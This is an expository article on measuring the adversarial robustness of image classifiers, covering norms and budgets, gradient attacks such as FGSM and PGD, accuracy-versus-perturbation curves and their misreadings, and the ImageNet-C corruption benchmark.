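# Measuring the robustness of neural networks that were not trained against attacks

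## Perturbations, attacks and the three ways a network can come to resist them

A neural network is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Most research on robustness concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Developers usually train them only to label ordinary photographs correctly, yet the trained networks still tolerate some changes to their inputs. How much they tolerate depends heavily on how the changes are made. A network may classify almost every image correctly after random noise has shifted all the pixels, but misclassify nearly all of them after an attacker has shifted the same pixels by less.

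Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), reported that an attacker could alter a network's prediction at will by making an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and found that the same images often fooled other networks with different architectures or training data. The weakness is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early known instances of such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and cites studies from 2004 that found adversarial examples for linear spam filters. Much confusion in the later literature comes from treating three claims as one: that a network resists random noise, that it has resisted the attacks tried so far, and that no attack within a given size can succeed.

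### Images, changes and their size

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), write it as a point x in [0,1]^(w·h·c), where w and h are the width and height in pixels and c is the number of colour channels. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each image is a point with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. The classifier takes such a point, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. A perturbation δ is a second list of 3,072 numbers that the tester adds to the first, so that the classifier receives x + δ.

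A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A test fixes a norm and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size of δ it allows. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change every pixel value by ε at once, while under an ℓ2 budget the attacker must choose between changing a few values a lot and many values a little. The public leaderboard described in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not equivalent, since changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

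The fractions come from the way image files store colour, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 means that each red, green and blue value may rise or fall by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range. Evidence is mixed on whether such changes are invisible, as papers often describe them. In human trials for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognised altered images most of the time from 4/255 upward, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Participants in the user study of *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) flagged only 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The two studies used different attacks, which probably explains part of the gap. When the second study compared four attacks at 16/255, people picked out 84% of the images from one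 and only about 30% from two others. So ε limits the change to each pixel but does not determine how visible the pattern is. Measured distortion does rise with the budget. On the attacked images in *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average score on a standard index of structural similarity (1 for identical images) fell from 0.85 at 8/255 to 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255.

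Whether a perturbation is visible matters less than whether the label still fits, since a visibly grainy photograph of a cat still shows a cat. At 16/255 the fit becomes doubtful. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows an ImageNet photograph of a bobsled in which an attack at that budget erased the kerb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated from a small human study that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fitted their original label. Those images were made to fool a network already trained to resist attack, which forces the attacker towards changes that are meaningful to people. By the paper's account of earlier work, images made to fool ordinarily trained networks mislead people only under time pressure. *Subtle adversarial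 image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) found a subtler effect without a time limit. People saw two altered versions of one picture and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. Their choices leaned slightly towards the version that networks also rated as more cat-like, at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

### Random and worst-case perturbations

A random perturbation comes from a distribution that does not depend on the network, such as independent noise on every pixel. A worst-case perturbation is chosen, within the same budget, to make a specific network fail on a specific image. The worst-case perturbation has a much larger effect, and a linear classifier shows why.

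Suppose a classifier separates cats from ships with a single score, s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each of the 3,072 pixel values and a positive score means "cat". Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the score by w·δ. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change each pixel value by at most ε. To push a cat towards "ship", the attacker lowers each pixel value by ε where its weight is positive and raises it by ε where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score, for a total drop of ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that if the n weights have average absolute value m, this drop is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixel values even though the limit on each one stays at ε.

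If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by ε, the products have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has an expected value of zero and a typical size of ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the coordinated change moves the score by 0.96 and the random one typically moves it by 0.017, a ratio of √3,072, or about 55. For a cat image with a score of 0.5, a coordinated change of little more than 4/255 per pixel value is enough to flip the sign of the score. A random change of 8/255 would have to land about 29 standard deviations from its mean to do the same. The ratio is largest when all weights have equal size, and would be much smaller if a few pixels had most of the total weight.

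Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result for the ℓ2 norm. To change the label given by a linear classifier on d inputs, a perturbation in a random direction must, with high probability, be roughly √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes it. They extended the theorem to nonlinear classifiers, provided the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply, and found that it described the deep networks of the time well. They also analyzed an intermediate case, in which the attacker can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor is then √(d/m), so an attacker who can search a subspace with 1% of the dimensions reduces it from about 55 to 10.

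A network can be very stable under random noise even when nearly every image lies close to a decision boundary. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that, of 2,000 large random perturbations, 4.15% caused an error on a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat and 0.2% on a picture of an aeroplane, though far smaller deliberate changes caused errors on both. Even a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

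Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to explain their weakness, since designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly on networks made of many linear pieces. The original image and its attacked version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. This counts against the idea that each image is surrounded by a single linear region. It is weaker evidence against the argument from dimension, which needs only that many small effects can add up in one direction. They may still do so across several pieces if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes.

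### How attackers search

Attackers can't calculate a deep network's worst perturbation directly from its weights, so they have to search for it. Most use the loss L, the quantity that training reduces, which is high when the network's scores fit the correct label badly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the loss.

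The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

For a linear classifier, this step is exactly the worst case. In a test on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable to people. For a deep network, the step is only a guess, because the gradient at x describes the immediate surroundings of x and may be misleading at a distance of ε.

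Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the one large step with many small ones and computes a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))].

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection that returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 network with each method at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on the attack as well as the network. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around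 each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that other gradient-based searches would do little better, though such searches could all miss an isolated point with much higher loss.

A tester who chooses PGD's settings badly will overrate the network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove that source of error with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that begin with steps of 2ε and halve them whenever progress stalls. One uses the customary cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. Such scaling changes no prediction but can shrink the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation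 that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and sends the network up to 5,000 trial images. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be scores for every class or just the final label. NIST also describes grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, and transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target. A network that resists a strong white-box attacker also resists a black-box one, but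 resisting a black-box attacker does not imply resisting a white-box one. The network that Mądry and colleagues tested kept 50.0% accuracy when seven-step PGD used its own gradients, and 86.0% when the adversarial images were made using a copy with ordinary training. Gradient masking is a property of a network that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist nearby.

### Ordinary training, adversarial training and certification

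Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training images small, without using any attack. The developer may leave the images clean or augment them in conventional ways, for instance with random crops and mirror images.

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all δ within the budget

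and y is the correct label. In practice the developer runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of images, using the network as it stands at that moment, and then updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, compare this with conventional augmentation, which takes an average over random changes where adversarial training takes a maximum. The maximum is expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one, and there is usually some loss of clean accuracy as well.

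Certification is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change the network's prediction for a given image. Some methods analyse the network's arithmetic directly. Others, known as randomized smoothing, certify the most common prediction over many noisy copies of the image. A certified network has such proofs for some share of its inputs. The proofs are valid however the network was trained, but Croce and colleagues note that they often badly understate the robustness of a network that was not trained for certification.

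Incidental robustness, finally, is whatever resistance to perturbation a network has without having trained against attacks. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term, and researchers more often write of the robustness of "standard" or "naturally trained" networks. The robustness is incidental because ordinary training does not optimize for it, so two networks with equally low average loss may differ widely in how close their decision boundaries lie to the images. Adding random noise during training does not necessarily make a network robust to attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

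## How an accuracy-versus-perturbation curve is built and read

A network's measured accuracy under attack depends on the perturbation budget, ε, that the tester picks. An accuracy-versus-perturbation curve shows the accuracy at every budget. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed these plots as "robustness curves" in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* because they considered the usual choice of a single ε and a single norm somewhat arbitrary.

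### From distances to a curve

The curve rests on one quantity per image. The minimum distance d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify image x. An image that the network already gets wrong needs no perturbation, so its distance is 0. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images whose distance exceeds ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) / (number of test images).

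At ε = 0, the curve's height is the clean accuracy. As ε grows, the curve can only fall or stay level, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use every perturbation that a smaller budget allows. The area under the whole curve equals the mean minimum distance. In a set of n images, an image with minimum distance d adds 1/n to the curve's height at every budget below d and nothing from d onward, so it contributes a rectangle of area d/n. These areas add up to the sum of the distances divided by n. Images misclassified without any perturbation have distance zero and contribute no area.

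Suppose a tester measures ℓ2 distances for two models on ten images. Model A has distances 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. Model B has two images at 0, six at 0.3, one at 0.35 and one at 0.4. Counting the images beyond each budget gives both curves (each range includes its lower end):

| Budget ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 70% | 80% |
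| 0.2 to 0.3 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.35 to 0.4 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.2 and above | 0% | 0% |

B is more accurate at ε = 0.25, by 80% to 50%, but A is more accurate at ε = 0.5, by 20% to 0%. Carlini and colleagues list the average or median minimum distance among the common definitions of robustness, and these also rank the two models differently. The average, which equals the area under the curve, is 0.38 for A and 0.255 for B, while the median is 0.25 for A and 0.3 for B. More than half of A's total comes from the two images at 0.8 and 1.2. All these figures are exact, so better measurement would not settle which model is more robust. The answer depends on how large a perturbation an attacker can make where the model is used.

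### Computing the curve

For a linear classifier, a tester can calculate the distances directly. If the score is s(x) = w·x + b, the ℓ∞ distance of a correctly classified image is |s(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the ℓ2 distance is |s(x)| divided by the Euclidean length of w. For the cat image from the previous section, the ℓ2 distance is about 0.90.

Deep networks require a search for misclassified points, which testers can run in two ways. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD looks for any misclassified point within a given ε. The tester runs it separately at each budget and plots the share of images still classified correctly. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB in AutoAttack, looks for the closest misclassified point. One run per image gives a distance, and counting how many distances exceed each ε gives the whole curve.

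Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned PGD into a minimum-norm attack by letting the perturbation budget change during the search. The attack uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and sets the budget to that distance. It shrinks the budget towards the smallest perturbation found so far after a success and expands it after a failure. These adjustments get smaller as the search continues.

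A tester can also search over ε by running an unmodified fixed-budget attack at different budgets. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) started at 1/255 for ℓ∞, then doubled the budget after each failure and halved it after each success until they had one budget that failed and one that worked. They then repeatedly tested the midpoint between the failing and working budgets, for ten runs in all.

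A curve built from attacks is an upper estimate of robust accuracy at every budget, because an imperfect search can miss misclassified points. When a fixed-budget attack fails, the tester counts the image as robust, though a misclassified point may still exist within the budget. A minimum-norm attack returns a point that does fool the network, so the distance it reports is at least the true minimum. If that distance is too large, the curve counts the image as robust at budgets where the network can already be fooled. A certified curve gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and a noise curve does not estimate it.

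If the tester runs a separate attack at each budget, the measured curve can rise, which is a sign that the attack failed at the larger budget. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network for reading ballot marks had 0% accuracy at a budget of 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. The tester can remove such rises by reusing each successful attack image at all larger budgets.

A short attack can overestimate robustness by a large amount that varies between networks. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that the scores of 17 encoders (networks that turn inputs into lists of features) fell by at least 20 percentage points when a longer attack replaced a ten-step one. The rank correlation between an encoder's score under the short attack and the size of its drop was −0.006, so a reader cannot correct a curve from a short attack by subtracting a typical amount.

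Software matters too. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For each image they recorded the smallest distance that any attack had found, and drew the curve of these smallest distances as the best available estimate. They then scored each attack by the formula

(cε₀ − S) / (cε₀ − S*),

where c is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, S is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and S* is the area under the best curve. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0, and one that always finds the smallest known distance scores 100%.

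No attack reached an average score of 100%. Under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the adaptive PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code but about 26% in another popular library. The library's version made five random starts instead of one and used up its allowance before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, two other versions of the same attack scored 97% and 39.1% under ℓ∞, and one difference between them was the default loss. So two curves labelled with the same attack may differ because of a default setting.

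A second plot, of accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries at a fixed budget, helps to reveal an attack that stopped too early. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) includes plots of this kind. If accuracy is still falling at the right-hand edge, the attack needed more steps or queries. A flat line is weaker evidence that the attack came close to the worst case, since a search can also stall far from it.

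### Curves that cross

The ranking of models A and B reverses twice, and two models can switch order any number of times. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) that for any two finite, disjoint sets of budgets, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more accurate at every budget in the first set and the other is more accurate at every budget in the second.

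The proof by Risse and colleagues uses only points on a line, with one class on the left, the other on the right, and a wide gap between them. Each classifier has its threshold in the gap, one near the left group and the other near the right, so both label every unperturbed point correctly. Within the range of budgets considered, an attacker can push only left-hand points across the left threshold and only right-hand points across the right one, so each classifier's curve depends on only one group. By choosing how far the points lie from the thresholds, Risse and colleagues make the two curves drop in turn, so that which classifier is more accurate changes between any budgets they choose.

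Results at a finite list of budgets therefore cannot alone determine how the networks rank at the budgets in between. The proof uses constructed data, but the same paper also reports crossings among the accuracy curves of five small CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracies calculated from the paper's error rates under PGD. "Margin training" here means adding a loss term that moves decision boundaries away from the training images.

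| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training for certification | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. All three budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10, so a researcher could have reported any one of these rankings in good faith. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

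The ordinarily trained network's curve is not lowest everywhere, even though that network comes last in every row. In tests by Dong and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network had 92.6% clean accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 87.3%. An iterative attack at 8/255 reduced these to 0% and 48.3%, so the two curves must cross somewhere between 0 and 8/255. The curves of two adversarially trained networks in the same study also crossed, with one network ahead at a budget of 0.05 and the other at 0.15. Both budgets exceed the 8/255, or about 0.03, that their developers had trained them for.

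### Areas and frontiers

The area under the curve summarizes it in a single number without singling out one perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, the most thorough attempt to rank networks this way, Scionis and colleagues measured 30 networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. All 30 had undergone some form of adversarial training, so the study tests the ranking method but provides no direct evidence about the robustness of networks that were not trained against attacks.

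Seven minimum-norm attacks were run on each network, with extra random starts and with versions aimed at particular wrong classes, and the smallest distance found for each image was kept. The resulting curve, called the attack frontier, is the lowest estimate of accuracy that this pool of attacks can provide. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so combinations that need less were also chosen with a greedy procedure, which repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the most improvement per query.

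The largest combination of attacks, with 12,000 queries per image, was compared with AutoAttack on 13 networks not used to choose it. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, its accuracy estimates were on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's, and for one ImageNet network the estimate fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points, so its published ℓ∞ figures are harder to improve on than its ℓ2 figures. The combination includes only white-box attacks that use gradients, so it may still overestimate the robustness of a network with gradient masking.

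To rank networks, Scionis and colleagues took, for each image, the largest distance that any network in the set achieved. The curve of these distances is the defence frontier, which is the curve a network would have if it matched the best real network on every image. A network's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the defence frontier.

Comparing networks by the area under the curve instead of by accuracy at a single budget can reverse their ranking. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 70.1% accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1 attacks kept 62.2%. On the index, the ℓ1-trained network scored higher, 73.9% to 58.3%. But the index has the same problem as the mean in the ten-image example. Its denominator is the same for every network, and the areas cover the complete curves, so it ranks networks exactly by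 their mean minimum distance. A few images with very large distances can therefore outweigh many with small ones.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by AutoAttack accuracy at ten different budgets. Across the range, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞. So the order depends on ε, but ranks exaggerate the changes when many networks have similar accuracy. At the standard ℓ2 budget, the ninth and fourteenth CIFAR-10 networks were only 3.4 points apart by the study's estimates.

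Scionis and colleagues suggest that a practitioner can reject a new network early if its curve under an attack with few queries already lies below the established network's curve under an attack with many, since more queries can only lower the new curve. This holds as long as the established network's curve stays where it is, but that curve is also an upper estimate, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new network's curve. To prove that one network is more robust than another at some perturbation budget, a researcher needs a lower bound for the better network as well as an upper bound for the worse one.

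### Why the curve starts almost straight

Close to ε = 0, the attack curves of very different networks have a similar shape. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarial error, defined as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, grows like Aε^B, with B between 0.9 and 1.3. At B = 1, accuracy falls in a straight line as ε increases. They found this power law in linear models, in deep networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and even in a network trained on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels.

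The gap between the network's two highest scores for an image, h₁ and h₂, is Δ = h₁ − h₂. A small perturbation changes the scores almost linearly, so an attack of size ε reduces the gap to about Δ − gε, where g is the rate at which the gap shrinks as ε grows. The predicted class changes once ε exceeds Δ/g. Cubuk and colleagues simplify by using the average g for all images. The share of images whose predicted class changes is then the share with Δ smaller than gε.

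For small ε, that share depends only on how common near-ties are. If p is the density of gaps close to zero, it is approximately

p · g · ε,

which is proportional to ε whenever p is a positive constant. To see why p should be one, Cubuk and colleagues treat the scores as independent draws from a common distribution. A very small gap between the top two is then about as likely as a slightly larger one, so the density levels off at a positive value instead of dropping to zero. Trained networks do not produce independent scores, but the gaps measured in real networks were spread in nearly the same way.

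The exponent depends partly on the attack. Cubuk and colleagues measured exponents between 1.8 and 2.5 with a single-step attack that pushes each image towards its lowest-scoring class. This attack does not directly target the near-tie between the top two classes.

Results at tiny budgets are easy to misread because the curve starts straight. With an exponent of 1, a network that loses 20 points of accuracy at some small budget will lose about 2 points at a tenth of that budget. With exponents of 0.9 and 1.3, the loss would be about 2.5 points and 1 point. A researcher can therefore make almost any network look robust by shrinking ε, so high accuracy at a tiny budget means little without results for other networks at the same budget.

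The ranking of networks at tiny budgets does not carry over to larger ones. At a budget of 0.2/255, all the ImageNet networks that Cubuk and colleagues studied lost between 10 and 25 points of accuracy. NASNet-A, which was trained ordinarily, lost less accuracy than two networks trained on single-step adversarial images, although such training gave clear protection at larger budgets. Extrapolating the initial straight line to larger budgets is also unreliable, because the accuracy loss levels off there.

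In the derivation by Cubuk and colleagues, near-ties explain why the curve is straight, but its steepness also depends on g. For the linear classifier of the previous section, g is the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixel values. Dimension can therefore still account for much of the difference in steepness between curves, so the derivation does not fully support their conclusion that adversarial examples are common because near-ties are common and not because images have many dimensions.

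### Common reading errors

The horizontal axis may use any of several units. Cubuk and colleagues use the scale from 0 to 255, so a reader who read their ε of 0.2 as a fraction of the brightness range would overstate it by a factor of 255. For ImageNet, Dong and colleagues divide the perturbation's ℓ2 length by the square root of the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of about 0.032 on their axis is an ordinary ℓ2 length of about 12.

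Preprocessing can cause a similar mistake that isn't visible on the plot. Many developers rescale images before the network's first layer by subtracting an average value and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 to the rescaled image is a change of 2/255 to the original. A tester who mistakenly sets the budget for the rescaled image will attack with a quarter of the stated strength and report a curve four times as wide as it should be.

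Curves measured in different norms are not interchangeable. For a linear classifier, Göpfert and colleagues proved that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. The stretching factor depends on the weights, so it differs between classifiers. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. If the decision boundary is curved, changing the norm can also change the shape of the accuracy curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary, so accuracy under ℓ2 attack drops from 100% to 0% in a single step. The same points lie at various ℓ∞ distances from the boundary, so their ℓ∞ curve descends in several steps.

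Papers also put different quantities on the vertical axis. At ε = 0.25 in the ten-image example, models A and B have robust accuracies of 50% and 80%. Cinà and colleagues count every image not classified correctly under attack as an attack success, which gives success rates of 50% and 20%. Dong and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which gives 44% and 0%. Göpfert and colleagues ignore the correct labels in their margin curves and count images whose prediction changes, so every network has a perfect score at zero perturbation.

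Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy hides initial mistakes in the same way. Below ε = 0.1, model A gets nine images right and model B eight, but both score 100% after the division. Even a classifier that labels every image "cat" would score 100% at every budget, although its accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10%. The plain accuracy curve avoids this problem because it starts at clean accuracy.

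No perturbation can make the "cat" classifier misclassify a cat, so the area under its complete curve is infinite. Averaging over a limited range of perturbation sizes avoids this problem, but the choice of limit can then change which model scores higher. In the ten-image example, the area up to ε = 0.3 is 0.24 for B and 0.21 for A, but A has the larger area once the range extends past about 0.42.

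The data can suggest a sensible upper limit for the perturbation budget. Risse and colleagues found that the closest pair of images with different labels among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images was 0.27 apart in ℓ∞ distance. No classifier can protect both images at a budget of half that distance, about 34/255, because the point midway between them is within reach of both. For a collection of German traffic signs, the smallest distance was 0.07, so the limit is about 9/255. A budget of 8/255 is therefore well below the limit for CIFAR-10 but close to it for the traffic signs.

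A curve drawn through only a few tested budgets can miss a sudden drop in accuracy. If a tester measured model B only at 0.25 and 0.4 and joined the points, the line would show a steady decline from 80% to 0%, but three-quarters of that drop happens at exactly 0.3. Risse and colleagues saw a milder change in two networks trained with a budget of 0.1, whose curves changed slope at about that value. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries only just beyond the budget.

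The curve for an ordinarily trained network needs closely spaced budgets near zero. In one set of tests by Dong and colleagues, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and one with an early defence called DeepDefense both had 0% accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255. Their median distances differed, at about 0.003 and 0.001 respectively, but both were less than one brightness step out of 255.

Because the test images are a sample, measured robust accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true robust accuracy and n is the number of independent images. At p = 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points with 100 images, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. If the network misclassifies all 100 images under attack, using the measured accuracy of 0% for p wrongly gives an error of zero, although a true robust accuracy of up to about 3% is still compatible with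 the result.

Those margins apply to one budget chosen in advance. A claim about the whole curve, such as where two curves cross, needs a wider band, because the band has to hold at every budget at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% band of about 14 percentage points either way with 100 images and 4 with 1,000.

Testing two networks on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their robust accuracy. Suppose the networks correctly classify 50% and 53% of 1,000 images under attack. If the testers used a separate sample for each network, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and the 3-point lead could easily be chance. If they used the same images, and the networks' results differed on only 9% of them, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Using more images reduces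 only this sampling error. A weak attack would still overestimate robust accuracy by the same amount on average.

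## Accuracy under random noise

Testing a network with random noise is simpler than attacking it. A tester adds noise to each test image, checks whether the prediction is still correct, and repeats the test at several noise strengths. The test requires no search that could fail, so the only error in the measured accuracy is sampling error. But the result is an average over many perturbations, while an attacker needs only one that makes the prediction wrong. How much we can infer about the worst case from the average depends on the shape of the decision boundary.

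### Noise curves and ImageNet-C

Most noise curves use Gaussian noise. The tester adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The curve plots accuracy against σ. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.1 shifts about a third of them by more than 0.1.

When noise of strength σ is added to an image with n pixel values, the squared changes add up to about nσ², so the ℓ2 length of the noise is close to σ√n. At σ = 0.1, this length is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, eleven times the standard ℓ2 perturbation budget of ε = 0.5, and 38.8 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Treating σ as ε when comparing a noise curve with an ℓ2 attack curve would therefore understate the size of the noise by a factor of 55 for the CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the larger one.

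*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. Three are noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the randomness of light reaching a sensor) and impulse noise (which looks like coloured salt and pepper). The others are kinds of blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital changes such as pixelation. Each has five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to destructive. Developers are not supposed to train on any of these corruptions.

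The benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. If E(s,c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) is AlexNet's, the network's corruption error is

CE(c) = 100 × [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, divides a network's error on each of the 15 corruptions by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, then averages the results. The division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The relative mCE first subtracts each network's clean error, including AlexNet's, from its error on each corruption, so it measures how much accuracy the network loses. Lower scores are better on both measures.

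| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy fell slightly further from its clean level than AlexNet's did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet in handling corruptions came almost entirely from better clean accuracy. The later designs improved on both scores, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. DenseNet-121 had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite a higher clean error. These are all convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2017, so the figures are a poor guide to the error rates of current vision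 models.

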